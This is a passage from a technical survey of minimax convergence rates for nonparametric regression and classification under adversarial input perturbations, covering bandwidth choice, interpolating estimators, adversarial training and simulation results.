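An adversary can change the predictions of such a network by at most Kε. A larger K lets the network approximate f₀ better, with an error of order K^(−β/(d+1)) up to logarithms, but it also requires a larger network, which is harder to estimate. The best compromise has K of order n^((d+1)/(2d+3β)), and the adversarial excess risk is then at most of order

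n^(−β/(2d+3β)) + ε·n^(−(d+3β−1)/(2d+3β)).

For d = 2 and β = 1 this is n^(−1/7) + ε·n^(−4/7), so the attack size hardly affects it. The network is compared with other functions under the same attack, and flattening that helps against the attack does not count as an error.

The radius ε does affect the bound on clean inputs. The network's clean risk is at most its adversarial risk, which exceeds the lowest achievable adversarial risk by at most the bound above. The best smooth function for clean data has a bounded slope, so perturbing its inputs raises its loss by at most order ε. The clean excess risk is therefore at most of order n^(−β/(2d+3β)) + ε, a bound that tends to zero only if ε does.

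The table gives four of their bounds for d = 2 and β = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the largest radius that does not slow the rate.

| Loss | Measure | Bound | Largest radius | At n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded slope | Adversarial excess risk | n^(−1/7) + ε·n^(−4/7) | Any | Any |
| Bounded slope | Clean excess risk | n^(−1/7) + ε | n^(−1/7) | 0.27 |
| Bounded slope | Excess risk over an order-1 Wasserstein ball | n^(−1/7) + ε·n^(3/7) | n^(−4/7) | 0.005 |
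| Squared | Average squared distance from f₀ | n^(−2/9) + ε·n^(1/3) | n^(−5/9) | 0.006 |

An order-1 Wasserstein adversary can concentrate its movement where the network is steepest, so the full slope limit K multiplies ε. The same happens in the bound for squared loss, which in general is

n^(−2β/(2d+5β)) + ε·n^((d+1)/(2d+5β)).

The largest radius that keeps the rate is therefore of order n^(−(d+2β+1)/(2d+5β)). With β = 1, the exponent is −4/7 in one dimension and approaches −1/2 as d grows. This is close to the 1/√n rule for linear and kernel models, but here it is only an upper limit, so a radius of zero also keeps the rate. None of the four bounds improves as ε increases, so they limit how large the perturbation can be without slowing convergence but do not show a benefit from perturbing.

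The rates are also slow. At n = 10,000, the squared-loss rate n^(−2/9) is 0.13, compared with a minimax rate of 0.01 without an attack. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their bounds are tight and have no lower bound that depends on the attack size. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) studies this question for the largest error.

Their bounds on the average error do not control the largest error either. With squared loss, d = 2 and β = 1, the slope limit K grows as n^(1/3), so a spike of height 1 can be as narrow as n^(−1/3). Such a spike adds only about n^(−2/3) to the average squared error, far less than the bound of about n^(−2/9).

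### Networks that fit every label

At very small radii, a flexible network can fit all the noise in the labels and still have a good average error. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* for networks with more parameters than examples. The clean squared error of their networks shrinks at the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors.

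Such a network follows a good estimate of f₀ almost everywhere and takes the value of the noisy label in a small cube around each training input. The n cubes have a total volume of order nε^d, and the squared error inside them does not shrink. To keep their contribution within the minimax rate, nε^d must be at most n^(−2β/(2β+d)), so

ε ≤ n^(−1/d − 2β/(d(2β+d))).

With d = 2, β = 1 and n = 10,000, this limit is 0.001. The theorem also requires ε to be below one sixth of the smallest distance between two training inputs, so that the cubes stay apart. Among 10,000 uniformly random inputs, the closest pair is so close that this condition typically lowers the limit to about 0.00001.

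Shi and colleagues prove that good solutions exist but leave open how an optimisation algorithm would find one. A network that fits poorly between the cubes can also have zero training loss. Even a good solution has a spike at every training input, and each spike is as tall as the noise in that input's label, so the largest error does not shrink as n grows.

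## Nonparametric regression under attack: when the attack starts to matter

Suppose that the training data are clean, but someone will attack the fitted model by moving each new input by up to r. The person fitting the model chooses only how much to smooth. Peng and Yang worked out how small the error can be in this setting and how large r must be before it makes the problem harder. They average, over new inputs x, the quantity

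max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of (f̂(x′) − f₀(x))²,

where f̂ is the fitted function and f₀ the true one. The prediction at the moved input has to match the true value at the original input, so any change in f₀ between the two counts as error. If f₀(x) = x and r = 0.1, even f₀ itself has an error of about 0.01.

The minimax rate for this error is

r^(2·min(1,β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The second term is the rate without an attack. The first is the square of the largest change in f₀ that a move of length r can cause. For β up to 1, that change is of order r^β. A smoother function can still have a slope, so the change is of order r for all β above 1. The result assumes that the input density is bounded above and away from zero on the unit cube, that the noise has light tails, and that f₀ and its derivatives are bounded. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), Peng and Yang's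 rates are the first for Hölder functions under attacks on new inputs.

The shape of the attack does not affect the rate when f₀ is equally smooth along every coordinate. An attacker who can change only one coordinate does damage of the same order as one who can move in every direction, because functions in the class can be steep along any coordinate. Shape matters if f₀ is smoother along some coordinates than others. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, Peng and Yang's earlier paper on the largest error, covers this case for smoothness up to 1. For example, an attack of size 0.01 can add an error of order 0.1 along a coordinate with smoothness ½, but only 0.01 along one with smoothness 1.

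### The critical radius

The attack starts to matter when its term reaches the ordinary rate. Taking square roots and setting the two terms equal gives r^min(1,β) = n^(−β/(2β+d)), so the critical radius is of order

- n^(−1/(2β+d)) for β up to 1,
- n^(−β/(2β+d)) for β above 1.

Ignoring constants, for n = 10,000 and d = 2 this is n^(−1/4) = 0.1 when β = 1 and n^(−1/3) = 0.046 when β = 2. The table includes two more values of β and the ordinary bandwidth n^(−1/(2β+d)) from the first section.

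| β | Ordinary squared error | Ordinary bandwidth | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.0022 | 0.22 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.40 | 0.025 |

The critical radius rises with the smoothness β up to β = 1 and then falls. At r = 0.046, going from β = 0.5 to β = 1 cuts the attack term from 0.046 to 0.002 but the ordinary error only from 0.046 to 0.01, so the attack term needs a larger radius to dominate. Above β = 1, more smoothness lowers the ordinary error but not the attack term, so the attack term dominates at a smaller radius.

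For an attack of fixed size, the same formula gives the sample size beyond which more data help little. With r = 0.1 and d = 2, this sample size is 10,000 for β = 1 and 1,000 for β = 2. Beyond it, the error stays near 0.01.

### The best prediction for a moved input

The earlier paper's argument is simpler because it uses the largest error over all inputs instead of the average. If the model receives the input x′, the original input could be anywhere within r of x′, so the true value could be anywhere between the lowest and highest values of f₀ in that ball. Predicting the midpoint of this range limits the error to half its width, and no other prediction can guarantee a smaller error. For f₀(x) = √|x − ½| and r = 0.1, the largest error is 0.316 when predicting f₀(x′) and 0.224 when predicting the midpoint, so the true function is not always the best predictor under attack.

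In practice you don't know f₀, so you compute the midpoint from an estimate f̃. If f̃ is within s of f₀ everywhere, its highest and lowest values in each ball are within s of those of f₀, and so is the midpoint. The largest error under attack is then at most s plus half the largest range of f₀ in any ball. Every method has a largest error of at least half that range. Its error is also at least what it would be without an attack, since the attacker can leave the inputs alone. The sum of two quantities is at most twice the larger one, so the midpoint method is within a factor of two of the best possible if f̃ is the best possible estimate for clean inputs. For Hölder functions, the largest error has a rate of (log n/n)^(β/(2β+d)) + r^min(1,β).

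Peng and Yang ran simulations with inputs drawn uniformly from the unit square. They compared local linear regression alone, with the midpoint method, and with a ridge penalty of r² on the slope of each local fit. In one case f₀ was the distance from the centre of the square, and the attacker could change each coordinate by up to r. With 200 examples and 100 repetitions, the error under attack was 0.0273 for local linear regression alone, 0.0271 with the ridge penalty and 0.0221 with the midpoint method, each with a standard error of 0.001. They explain that the ridge penalty limits the slope within each local fit but not the differences between neighbouring fits, which the attacker can also exploit.

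Two details weaken this comparison. First, the true attack size is unclear. The paper gives r as 0.5 here, but its attacks only go up to 0.1, and a radius of 0.5 would give any method a largest error of at least 0.35. Second, the bandwidths follow n^(−1/(β+d)) instead of n^(−1/(2β+d)). At n = 200, this gives 0.17 instead of the recommended 0.27. The smaller bandwidth made the local linear fits noisier than they should have been, which may have exaggerated the benefit of taking midpoints.

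The shape of the error curves fits the theory better. For √(x₁x₂), which has β = ½, the error rose quickly at small r and then more slowly, as √r does. For the distance function, it rose roughly linearly. For a third function, steep in one coordinate and nearly flat in the other, attacks along the steep coordinate raised the error more.

### A local estimator and its bandwidth

For average error, Peng and Yang use a piecewise local polynomial estimator, which divides the unit cube into cells of width about h. For each cell, they fit a polynomial by weighted least squares to the training points within h of the cell's centre, and use it for every input in the cell. The polynomial's degree must be at least the largest whole number below β. A small ridge term keeps the fit stable when the nearby points do not determine the polynomial well. The bandwidth h is of the same order as the larger of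 r and n^(−1/(2β+d)).

To bound the error, split it into two parts:

f̂(x′) − f₀(x) = [f̂(x′) − f₀(x′)] + [f₀(x′) − f₀(x)].

The first part is the estimation error at the worst point within r of x, and the second is the change in the true function, which is at most of order r^min(1,β). The first part can be large even when the average error on clean inputs is low. Peng and Yang describe an estimator that is badly wrong at exp(n) evenly spaced points and accurate everywhere else. These errors don't affect its average clean error, because isolated points have probability zero, but an attacker with r = exp(−n) can always reach one of them.

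A piecewise polynomial cannot have such isolated errors, because each cell has a single fit. The attacker can only choose among the cells within reach, of which there are at most about (2r/h + 2)^d. If h is at least r, that is at most 16 cells in two dimensions, however large n is, and the worst of 16 fits is only a constant factor worse than a typical one. For general h, the squared estimation error is at most of order

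h^(2β) + log(1 + r/h)/(n·h^d).

Widening the bandwidth h to r raises the squared bias to r^(2β) and lowers the variance. Since r is below 1, the squared bias is still no larger than the attack term, r^(2·min(1,β)). With n = 10,000, d = 2, β = 2 and r = 0.3, widening h from 0.22 to 0.3 raises the squared bias from about 0.002 to 0.008, while the attack term is 0.09.

Peng and Yang's bound does not require the adjusted bandwidth, although they call it crucial. If h stays at the ordinary bandwidth while r grows, the variance term gains only the factor log(1 + r/h), and the attack term grows faster than that. With β = 1, h = 0.1 and r = 0.4, for example, the variance term is about 0.016 and the attack term is 0.16. Both bandwidths therefore give the same rate, and which has the lower error depends on constants left out of the theory. In classification, by contrast, protecting the labels can require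 a larger bandwidth.

### Why no method can do better

The ordinary rate is a lower bound because the attacker may do nothing. To show that the attack term is also a lower bound, the proof needs a starting function f₀ that changes noticeably when an input is moved. Proofs of ordinary minimax bounds often start from f₀ = 0 and add small bumps that the data cannot reliably detect, but moving an input hardly changes the value of such a flat function. Peng and Yang instead choose an f₀ that varies by order r^min(1,β) within the attacker's reach over a sizeable part of the cube. For β up to 1, f₀ is a row of plateaus that repeats every 8r, with sides that rise as the distance to the power β. For β above 1, it is a single smooth ramp across the cube.

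If an estimate is close to f₀, it varies about as much as f₀ does within the attacker's reach, and the attacker can exploit that variation. If it is too flat to exploit, it is far from f₀ even on clean inputs. Either way, the error is at least of the order of the attack term. Because the plateaus have flat tops and bottoms, f₀ takes its high and low values on regions of positive volume, so an estimate that misses those values cannot match f₀ closely on average.

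### Adapting to unknown smoothness

The bandwidth formula requires β, which you rarely know. Peng and Yang's adaptive estimator chooses a bandwidth for each cell from the data by Lepski's method, which compares fits at different bandwidths. The method selects the widest bandwidth whose fit agrees with the fit at every smaller bandwidth h′, up to a tolerance of order

√(log n/(n·h′^d)).

With n = 10,000, d = 2 and all constants equal to 1, the tolerance is 0.30 for comparisons with h′ = 0.1 and 0.15 for h′ = 0.2. As long as the fits differ by no more than the tolerance, any extra bias in the wider one is no larger than the noise. When f₀ curves too much over a wide neighbourhood, the difference exceeds the tolerance and the method keeps a narrower neighbourhood.

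The method also works when r is unknown, but it needs an upper bound on β to set the degree of the polynomials. It also needs a large enough constant in the tolerance, and the theorem doesn't give a value for this constant.

Adapting to unknown smoothness adds a logarithmic factor to the ordinary part of the rate, which becomes (n/log n)^(−2β/(2β+d)). For n = 10,000, d = 2 and β = 1, this is 0.03 instead of 0.01. The attack term does not change, so the attack radius now has to reach about 0.17, instead of 0.1, before that term dominates the bound. For the largest error, adapting adds no further factor, because the best possible rate already contains the logarithm. For average error under attack, it is an open question whether the factor can be avoided. Without an attack, methods such as cross-validation avoid it for average error, but no method can avoid it for the error at a single point.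 The error under attack shares features with both, since it averages over inputs but takes the worst point near each one.

### Adversarial training is a different method

The lower bound applies to every method, including adversarial training, but the upper bound applies only to the local polynomial estimators. These theorems therefore do not show that min-max training attains the rate, and the rule for h is not a rule for the training radius ε.

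Peng and Yang connect their error measure to TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training. Its objective adds the ordinary loss to the largest change in the model's prediction within the radius. With squared loss and equal weights, the expected objective minus the noise variance is between half and five times the adversarial error. The function that minimises the expected objective therefore has an adversarial error at most ten times the lowest possible. However, training minimises the objective on n noisy examples, so a proof for the trained model would have to bound the difference between that objective and the expected one.

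Imaizumi's corrected version of adversarial training attains the rate, up to logarithmic factors. If an estimator's largest clean error is s, splitting the error as above bounds its adversarial error by 2s² plus twice the attack term. The training radius ε need not depend on r. But the same argument shows that Imaizumi's preliminary estimate attains the rate without any adversarial training.

### Fitting every label

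An interpolator can have the best possible rate on clean inputs, much like the overfitted networks in the previous section. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that interpolators no longer achieve the best possible rate under even a small attack.

Whenever a training input lies within r of a new input, the attacker can move the new input onto it and expose the full noise in its label. The balls of radius r around the n training inputs have a total volume of order n·r^d, so roughly that share of new inputs is exposed, and each has a squared error of about the noise variance. For exact interpolators the minimax rate becomes

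r^(2·min(1,β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + n·r^d,

as long as n·r^d tends to zero. With n = 10,000, d = 2 and β = 1, the new term reaches the ordinary error of 0.01 at r = 0.001, a hundredth of the critical radius without interpolation. (The paper misprints that ordinary radius, with min(1, β) in the exponent where its own rate requires max(1, β).) The value 0.001 is also the limit on ε for those overfitted networks, because both calculations limit the total volume around the training inputs.

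Once r reaches about n^(−1/d), which is 0.01 here, most new inputs have a training input within distance r, and the error no longer tends to zero. At still larger r, the attacker can pick the noisiest of several labels. Among 100 normal noise values, for example, the one farthest from zero is typically about 2.7 standard deviations away. The error then grows as log(n·r^d), and predicting zero everywhere eventually does better.

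More data make this worse when r is fixed, because more noisy labels are then within reach of the attack. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. In higher dimensions the training inputs are farther apart, so the attack needs a larger radius to reach them.

An estimator that fits the labels only approximately can attain the ordinary rate under attack if it may miss each label by a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n). But a tolerance that large hardly forces the estimator to fit the noise, since even the largest of 10,000 normal noise values is only about four standard deviations. If the tolerance stays bounded as n grows, the rates for exact interpolation apply.

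Their simulations use one input, drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, and noise with variance 0.5. They compare six methods, including a local polynomial fit and two altered versions of it that move the prediction at each training input to within a set tolerance of the label. The table gives median squared errors over 100 repetitions for f₀(x) = x³ − x and n = 80.

| Method | No attack | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
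| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, within 0.91 of every label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with infinite weight at training inputs | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Smallest-weight neural network that fits every label | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods are indistinguishable on clean inputs, so the differences between them under attack come entirely from how closely they fit the labels. For x + cos(3x) and r = 0.1, increasing n from 80 to 300 lowered the error of the local polynomial from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the error of the version with infinite weights from 1.233 to 2.246.

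The theorem also covers neural networks whose training error is close enough to zero. Peng and Yang trained a network without adversarial perturbations on 300 cars from the Auto MPG dataset, predicting fuel consumption from weight and horsepower, and repeated this for 100 random splits of the data. The median clean error was lowest after 30 passes through the training data, at 0.595, and had risen by 14% to 0.681 after 1,000. When an attack could change each input, scaled from 0 to 1, by up to 0.1, the median error was lowest after 20 passes and rose from 1.313 to 3.042 between 30 and 1,000 passes. The attack raised the error less when the network used all seven predictors, as the theory predicts for higher dimensions, although the extra predictors also made the network more accurate.

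## Nonparametric classification under attack: smoothing the decision boundary

Moving an input a short distance changes the value of a smooth regression function only slightly, but in classification it can take the input across the decision boundary and reverse the predicted label. A classifier's vulnerability therefore depends on the size of its decision boundary and how many inputs lie near that boundary. Zhang and colleagues use this relationship to find the best possible error for smooth classification problems under attack. As in the regression setting, the training data are clean and only the test inputs are attacked.

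### Clean error plus vulnerable inputs

Adversarial excess risk here means the classifier's adversarial risk minus the clean risk of the Bayes classifier. Call an input vulnerable if the classifier predicts both labels somewhere within r of it, and call the probability of drawing such an input the boundary probability. For every classifier and every distribution, adversarial excess risk is at most

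clean excess risk + boundary probability,

and at least half of that sum.

At an input with η(x) = 0.8, the Bayes classifier predicts 1 and is wrong 20% of the time. A classifier that predicts 1 everywhere within r of x has the same error, so its excess error is 0. One that predicts 0 everywhere within r is wrong 80% of the time, so its excess error is 0.6. The attack makes no difference in either case. If the classifier predicts both labels within r, an attacker who knows the true label can always find a wrong prediction, so the error is 1 and the excess error is 0.8. In general, such a vulnerable input has an excess error of ½ + |η(x) − ½|, which lies between ½ and 1, so counting it as 1 overstates the excess error by at most a factor of two.

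*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, had already split adversarial risk exactly into clean error and a boundary term. That term counts only vulnerable inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so it depends on the labels, whereas the boundary probability depends only on the classifier's regions and the distribution of inputs. For uniform inputs on the unit square, one vertical boundary from top to bottom gives a boundary probability of 2r, and five well-separated ones give 10r.

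### Erase the island or keep it

Suppose inputs are uniform on the unit interval and η is above ½ except on a short interval of width h, where it dips below ½. The Bayes classifier predicts 0 on this short interval and 1 around it. If η has smoothness β, the dip can have depth of order h^β, however small h is.

You can erase the island by predicting 1 throughout. The clean cost is then the width times the depth, which is of order h^(β+1). Or you can keep it, which makes the inputs near its two edges vulnerable at a cost of order r. No classifier avoids the choice, because it either predicts a single label across the whole stretch or changes label somewhere. The two costs are equal when h^(β+1) = r, so the critical width is of order

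r^(1/(β+1)).

For a V-shaped dip with sides of slope 1, erasing an island of width h adds h²/2 to the error. Keeping it exposes the inputs within r of each edge, on both sides. These make up 4r of the inputs, and each adds about ½, for a total of 2r. At r = 0.01, erasing an island adds 0.005 if its width is 0.1 and 0.08 if its width is 0.4, while keeping it adds 0.02 in both cases. The two increases are equal at a width of 0.2.

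One island would cost at most order r. The margin condition determines how many there can be. On an island of width h and depth h^β, η is within h^β of ½ throughout, and the condition allows a total probability of only order h^(αβ) for such inputs. There can therefore be about h^(αβ−1) islands. If αβ is below 1, this number grows as the islands get narrower. At the critical width each costs about r, and together they cost

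r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

For example, with β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.0001, there can be about ten islands of width 0.01, and the total loss is about 0.001, or ten times r.

### The rate and its three regimes

When η is equally smooth in every direction, the minimax rate for adversarial excess risk is n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) plus an attack term. The transition radius is the perturbation radius r at which these two terms are equal.

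| Condition | Attack term | Transition radius |
|---|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)) |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | r·log(e/r) | n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) / log n |
| αβ > 1, or αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1 | r | n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) |

When αβ exceeds 1, the margin condition rules out large numbers of narrow islands. A single ordinary boundary still adds error of order r, which no classifier can avoid if both labels are common.

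The logarithm appears when αβ = 1 because η can then have one island at each of many scales, with widths such as 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64. Every island wider than the critical width contributes about r, and there are about log(1/r) of them. This cannot happen for β up to 1, because each time η crosses ½, it stays within t of ½ for a distance of at least order t^(1/β). With α = 1/β, the margin condition then allows only a fixed number of crossings.

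The attack term is the worst-case gap between the best classifier under attack and the Bayes classifier on clean inputs, so it remains even if you know the distribution exactly. The other term is the clean rate from the first section. The argument there needs an estimate of η that is accurate everywhere at once, which introduces a logarithmic factor. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, avoid that factor by showing that the estimate only needs to be accurate with high probability at each input separately.

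The result assumes that the input density is bounded above and away from zero on the unit cube, that αβ ≤ d, and that α·min(1, β) ≤ 1. If the last condition failed, η could not cross ½ inside the cube, and a constant prediction would be optimal under any attack.

### The bandwidth rule

To attain the rate, Zhang and colleagues estimate η with a separate polynomial in each cell of width h, much as in the regression case, and predict 1 where the polynomial is at least ½. For αβ < 1 and r no larger than h, and with h at least as wide as the ordinary bandwidth, the adversarial excess risk is at most of order

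h^(β(1+α)) + (n·h^d)^(−(1+α)/2) + r·h^(αβ−1).

The first two terms are the clean errors from smoothing and from noise, and the last is the boundary probability. A polynomial of limited degree can cross ½ only a few times along any line through a cell, so the boundary in each cell has an area of at most order h^(d−1), and the points within r of it fill a volume of at most order r·h^(d−1). Boundaries appear mostly in cells where η is within about h^β of ½, and under the margin condition there are at most about h^(αβ−d) such cells. Multiplying the number of cells by the volume in each gives r·h^(αβ−1).

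A wider bandwidth raises the smoothing error and lowers the boundary probability. They are equal at h = r^(1/(β+1)), the same width as before, so the rule is

h of order max(n^(−1/(2β+d)), r^(1/(β+1))).

In regression, Peng and Yang use r itself in place of r^(1/(β+1)), which is smaller.

For β = 1, d = 2, α = ½ and n = 10,000, ignoring all constants, the clean rate is n^(−3/8) ≈ 0.032 and the attack term is r^(3/4). The two are equal at the transition radius, r = n^(−1/2) = 0.01. For regression with the same β, d and n, the critical radius was 0.1. Above the transition, the recommended bandwidth is √r.

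| Attack radius | Bandwidth | Boundary probability | Boundary probability if h stays at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.089 | 0.126 |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.285 |

The wider bandwidth cuts the boundary probability but raises the clean error. At r = 0.09, the three terms add up to 0.33 with h = 0.3 and 0.35 with h = 0.1, so the adjustment hardly matters at this sample size. It matters more when r is far above the transition. At n = 100,000,000 and r = 0.01, the totals are 0.06 with the recommended bandwidth of 0.1 and 0.10 with the ordinary bandwidth of 0.01.

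### An attacker who does not know the label

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, studied classifiers that take a vote among the k nearest training inputs, and found that they tolerate much larger perturbations. For β up to 1, Xing and colleagues give a minimax rate of

max(r^(β(1+α)), n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d))).

In the running example, the attack term is r^1.5. At r = 0.01 it equals 0.001 instead of 0.032, and the transition radius is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

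The rate covers random noise and one particular attack. If η(x) is above ½, the attacker moves x to the point within r where η is lowest, and otherwise to the point within r where it is highest. This move depends only on x and the true η, so it does not depend on the fitted classifier, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The attack term is so much smaller because the move is also assumed not to depend on the input's actual label.

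Suppose an input has η(x) = 0.52. An attacker who must choose the move before knowing the label can at worst force a prediction of 0, which raises the chance of error by 0.04, from 0.48 to 0.52. An attacker who knows the label and can reach both predictions raises it by 0.52, from 0.48 to 1. Near a boundary η is close to ½, so attacks that ignore the label do little damage there. Under such an attack, keeping the V-shaped island from earlier would add only 4r² = 0.0004 to the error, compared with 0.02 when the attacker knows the label, so there would be little reason to erase it.

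Knowing the classifier would not help an attacker much without also knowing the label. If the estimate of η is within t of the truth everywhere, this attacker can cause a wrong prediction only where η is within about t + r^β of ½. The margin condition then bounds the excess risk by a term of order (t + r^β)^(1+α), which is the rate of Xing and colleagues up to a logarithm.

Their formula does not extend to smoother functions, although they suggest it does. For β = 2 and α = 1, it would give an attack term of r⁴, but their detailed expansion for smooth η gives r². This is because a perturbation of length r can still change η by order r. In that expansion, the fixed attack does 2d times as much damage as random noise of the same length.

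Xing and colleagues also studied adding the same random noise to the training inputs. For nearest neighbours, this does not change the leading term of the excess risk when r is small, even at some radii where the noise already slows convergence. In a simulation with five input variables, training on clean inputs did slightly better up to r = 0.5. At r = 3 and n = 64, training on noisy inputs reduced the excess error from 0.138 to 0.116.

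### Smoothness that differs by direction

Zhang and colleagues allow η to have a different smoothness βⱼ along each coordinate. The clean rate then depends on the harmonic mean of the βⱼ. The attack term depends only on the smallest βⱼ, because the attacker can move inputs along the roughest coordinate.

Suppose d = 2, α = ½ and n = 10,000. If both coordinates have smoothness ½, the clean rate is 0.1 and the attack term is √r, so the transition radius is 0.01. Raising the smoothness of the second coordinate to 1 lowers the clean rate to 0.063 but leaves the attack term at √r. The transition radius therefore falls to 0.004, and the attack starts to matter at a smaller radius.

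Write β̄ for the harmonic mean and β₋ for the smallest smoothness. The bandwidth along coordinate j is of order

max(n^(−β̄/(βⱼ(2β̄+d))), r^(β₋/(βⱼ(β₋+1)))).

With smoothness ½ in one direction and 1 in the other, this gives cells of 0.025 by 0.16 without an attack and 0.046 by 0.22 at r = 0.01. The cells are narrower in the rougher direction, and the attack widens them in both.

### Choosing the bandwidth by holdout

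The rule requires knowing the smoothness of η, so Zhang and colleagues choose the bandwidths from the data instead. They set aside about n/log n examples for validation and use the rest to fit a classifier for each combination of bandwidths from 1, ½, ¼ and so on, no smaller than r. They keep the classifier with the fewest validation examples that have a wrong prediction somewhere within distance r of them. Their method, ALPHA, repeats this over several random splits and takes a majority vote of the chosen classifiers.

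With n = 10,000, d = 2 and r = 0.01, there are 1,086 validation examples and 49 combinations of bandwidths. The expected adversarial excess risk of the selected classifier is at most twice that of the best candidate, plus a term of order

(log(2N)/m)^((1+α)/(2+α)),

where N is the number of candidates and m the number of validation examples. With α = ½ and constants ignored, the extra term is 0.038, slightly more than the clean rate of 0.032. It shrinks faster, though. At n = 1,000,000 and r = 0.001 it is about 0.003, compared with a clean rate of 0.006.

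The selection therefore does not slow the rate as long as α times the harmonic mean smoothness is below d. Unlike Peng and Yang's adaptive method for regression, it adds no logarithmic factor, but it requires r to be known.

### A limit on clean error

How much robustness can you get if clean excess risk must stay below a budget b? Zhang and colleagues answer this when the smallest smoothness is at most 1 and its product with α is below 1. With equal smoothness in every direction, a budget of b allows a bandwidth of up to b^(1/(β(1+α))). Putting this into r·h^(αβ−1) gives an attack term of order

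r·b^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))).

This holds for budgets between r^(β(1+α)) and r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)). Below that range the attack term stays at r^(αβ), and above it the budget no longer matters. The budget must also be at least a constant times the clean minimax rate, since no classifier can guarantee less.

For β = 1, α = ½, d = 2, r = 0.01 and n = 100,000,000, with constants ignored:

| Clean-risk budget | Bandwidth | Attack term |
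|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.032 |

The smallest budget equals the clean minimax rate. A classifier that stays within this budget on every problem in the class has an attack term about three times the best possible. Once r is well above the transition radius, no method can achieve both the best clean rate and the best rate under attack.

The conflict can be mild. In the paper's example with d = 1, β = 1, α = ½ and r = 1/√n, requiring the best clean rate raises the adversarial excess risk from order n^(−3/8) to order n^(−1/3). The ratio of these two rates is n^(1/24), which is about 1.5 at n = 10,000 and 1.8 at n = 1,000,000.

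### Simulations and cancer data

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues average a local linear and a local quadratic fit and take a vote over 11 splits. They use attack radii from 0 to 0.08 and repeat each simulation 100 times.

One simulation compares bandwidths chosen by validation under attack with bandwidths chosen on clean validation data. It uses 400 examples with one input variable, and η(x) = ½ + ¼(2x − 1)|2x − 1|. This function crosses ½ only once, but it stays within 0.01 of ½ for 20% of inputs, so a noisy fit can create false islands there. As r grew, the boundary probability rose sharply for the bandwidths chosen on clean data and much less for those chosen under attack. Validating under attack raised the clean excess risk only modestly.

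Another simulation has five stripes with alternating labels, where η has smoothness ½ across the stripes and is linear along them. Using separate bandwidths for the two directions gave noticeably lower adversarial risk than a common bandwidth at small radii, but the difference faded at large ones. At r = 0.08 even the Bayes classifier is vulnerable on 64% of inputs, so a better bandwidth can help less.

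The test of the budget curve uses 3,000 examples and an η with two islands, each about 0.10 wide. From the formula for η, erasing them would add about 0.016 and 0.032 to the clean error, while keeping either one at r = 0.02 increases error by at least 0.04. As the budget rose from 0.02 to 0.10, the adversarial excess risk stayed nearly constant at first, then fell and levelled off, as the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues used the true risks to choose the best classifier for each budget, so the results show which trade-offs were available among the fitted classifiers, but a user with only the data might not find them.

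They also compared ALPHA with two robust nearest-neighbour methods and two neural networks, one trained with standard adversarial training and one with TRADES. In simulations with 200 to 600 examples, ALPHA had the lowest adversarial risk at small and moderate radii and was competitive at larger ones. The inputs were uniform and η was rough in only one direction, which suits ALPHA's use of a separate bandwidth for each coordinate.

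The real dataset has 569 breast tumours, 212 of them malignant, and the task is to tell malignant from benign using three measurements of cell nuclei. Zhang and colleagues replaced each measurement with its rank, scaled to between 0 and 1. They set every method's training radius to 0.08 and averaged the test error over 17 attack radii and 100 random splits.

| Method | Average test error | Standard error |
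|---|---|---|
| ALPHA | 6.35% | 0.17% |
| Network, adversarial training | 6.79% | 0.18% |
| Network, TRADES | 7.01% | 0.19% |
| Nearest neighbours, pruned training data | 8.92% | 0.22% |
| Robust 1-nearest-neighbour | 9.61% | 0.24% |

ALPHA performed about as well as the networks at small attack radii and better at larger ones. Its average lead over standard adversarial training was half a case in a test set of about 114. The nearest-neighbour methods did worse at every radius.

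## Adversarially trained classifiers as the radius shrinks to zero

The local estimators in the last two sections attain the best possible rates, but they do not solve the min-max problem of adversarial training. A separate theory covers that problem for classification when the loss counts errors and the classifier can take any shape. Training then means choosing the region A of inputs where the classifier predicts 1. The theory bounds how far the boundary of A lies from the Bayes boundary, first with unlimited data and then with n examples.

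### A penalty on the length of the boundary

As the previous section mentioned, adversarial risk splits exactly into clean risk and a boundary term:

adversarial risk = clean risk + P(the example is correct but within ε of the boundary).

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, call the last term, divided by ε, a nonlocal perimeter. To see why, let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the densities of examples with labels 1 and 0, so that p₀ + p₁ is the input density. The correctly classified examples near the boundary are the 1s in a strip of width ε just inside A and the 0s in a strip of width ε just outside. Together, for small ε, these examples have probability of about ε times the length of the boundary, weighted by the input density.

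García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out how the best boundary moves as ε grows from zero. In one dimension, let b be the right-hand end of an interval where the classifier predicts 1. Moving b slightly to the right saves the 1s at b − ε from attack and exposes the 0s at b + ε, so at the best position

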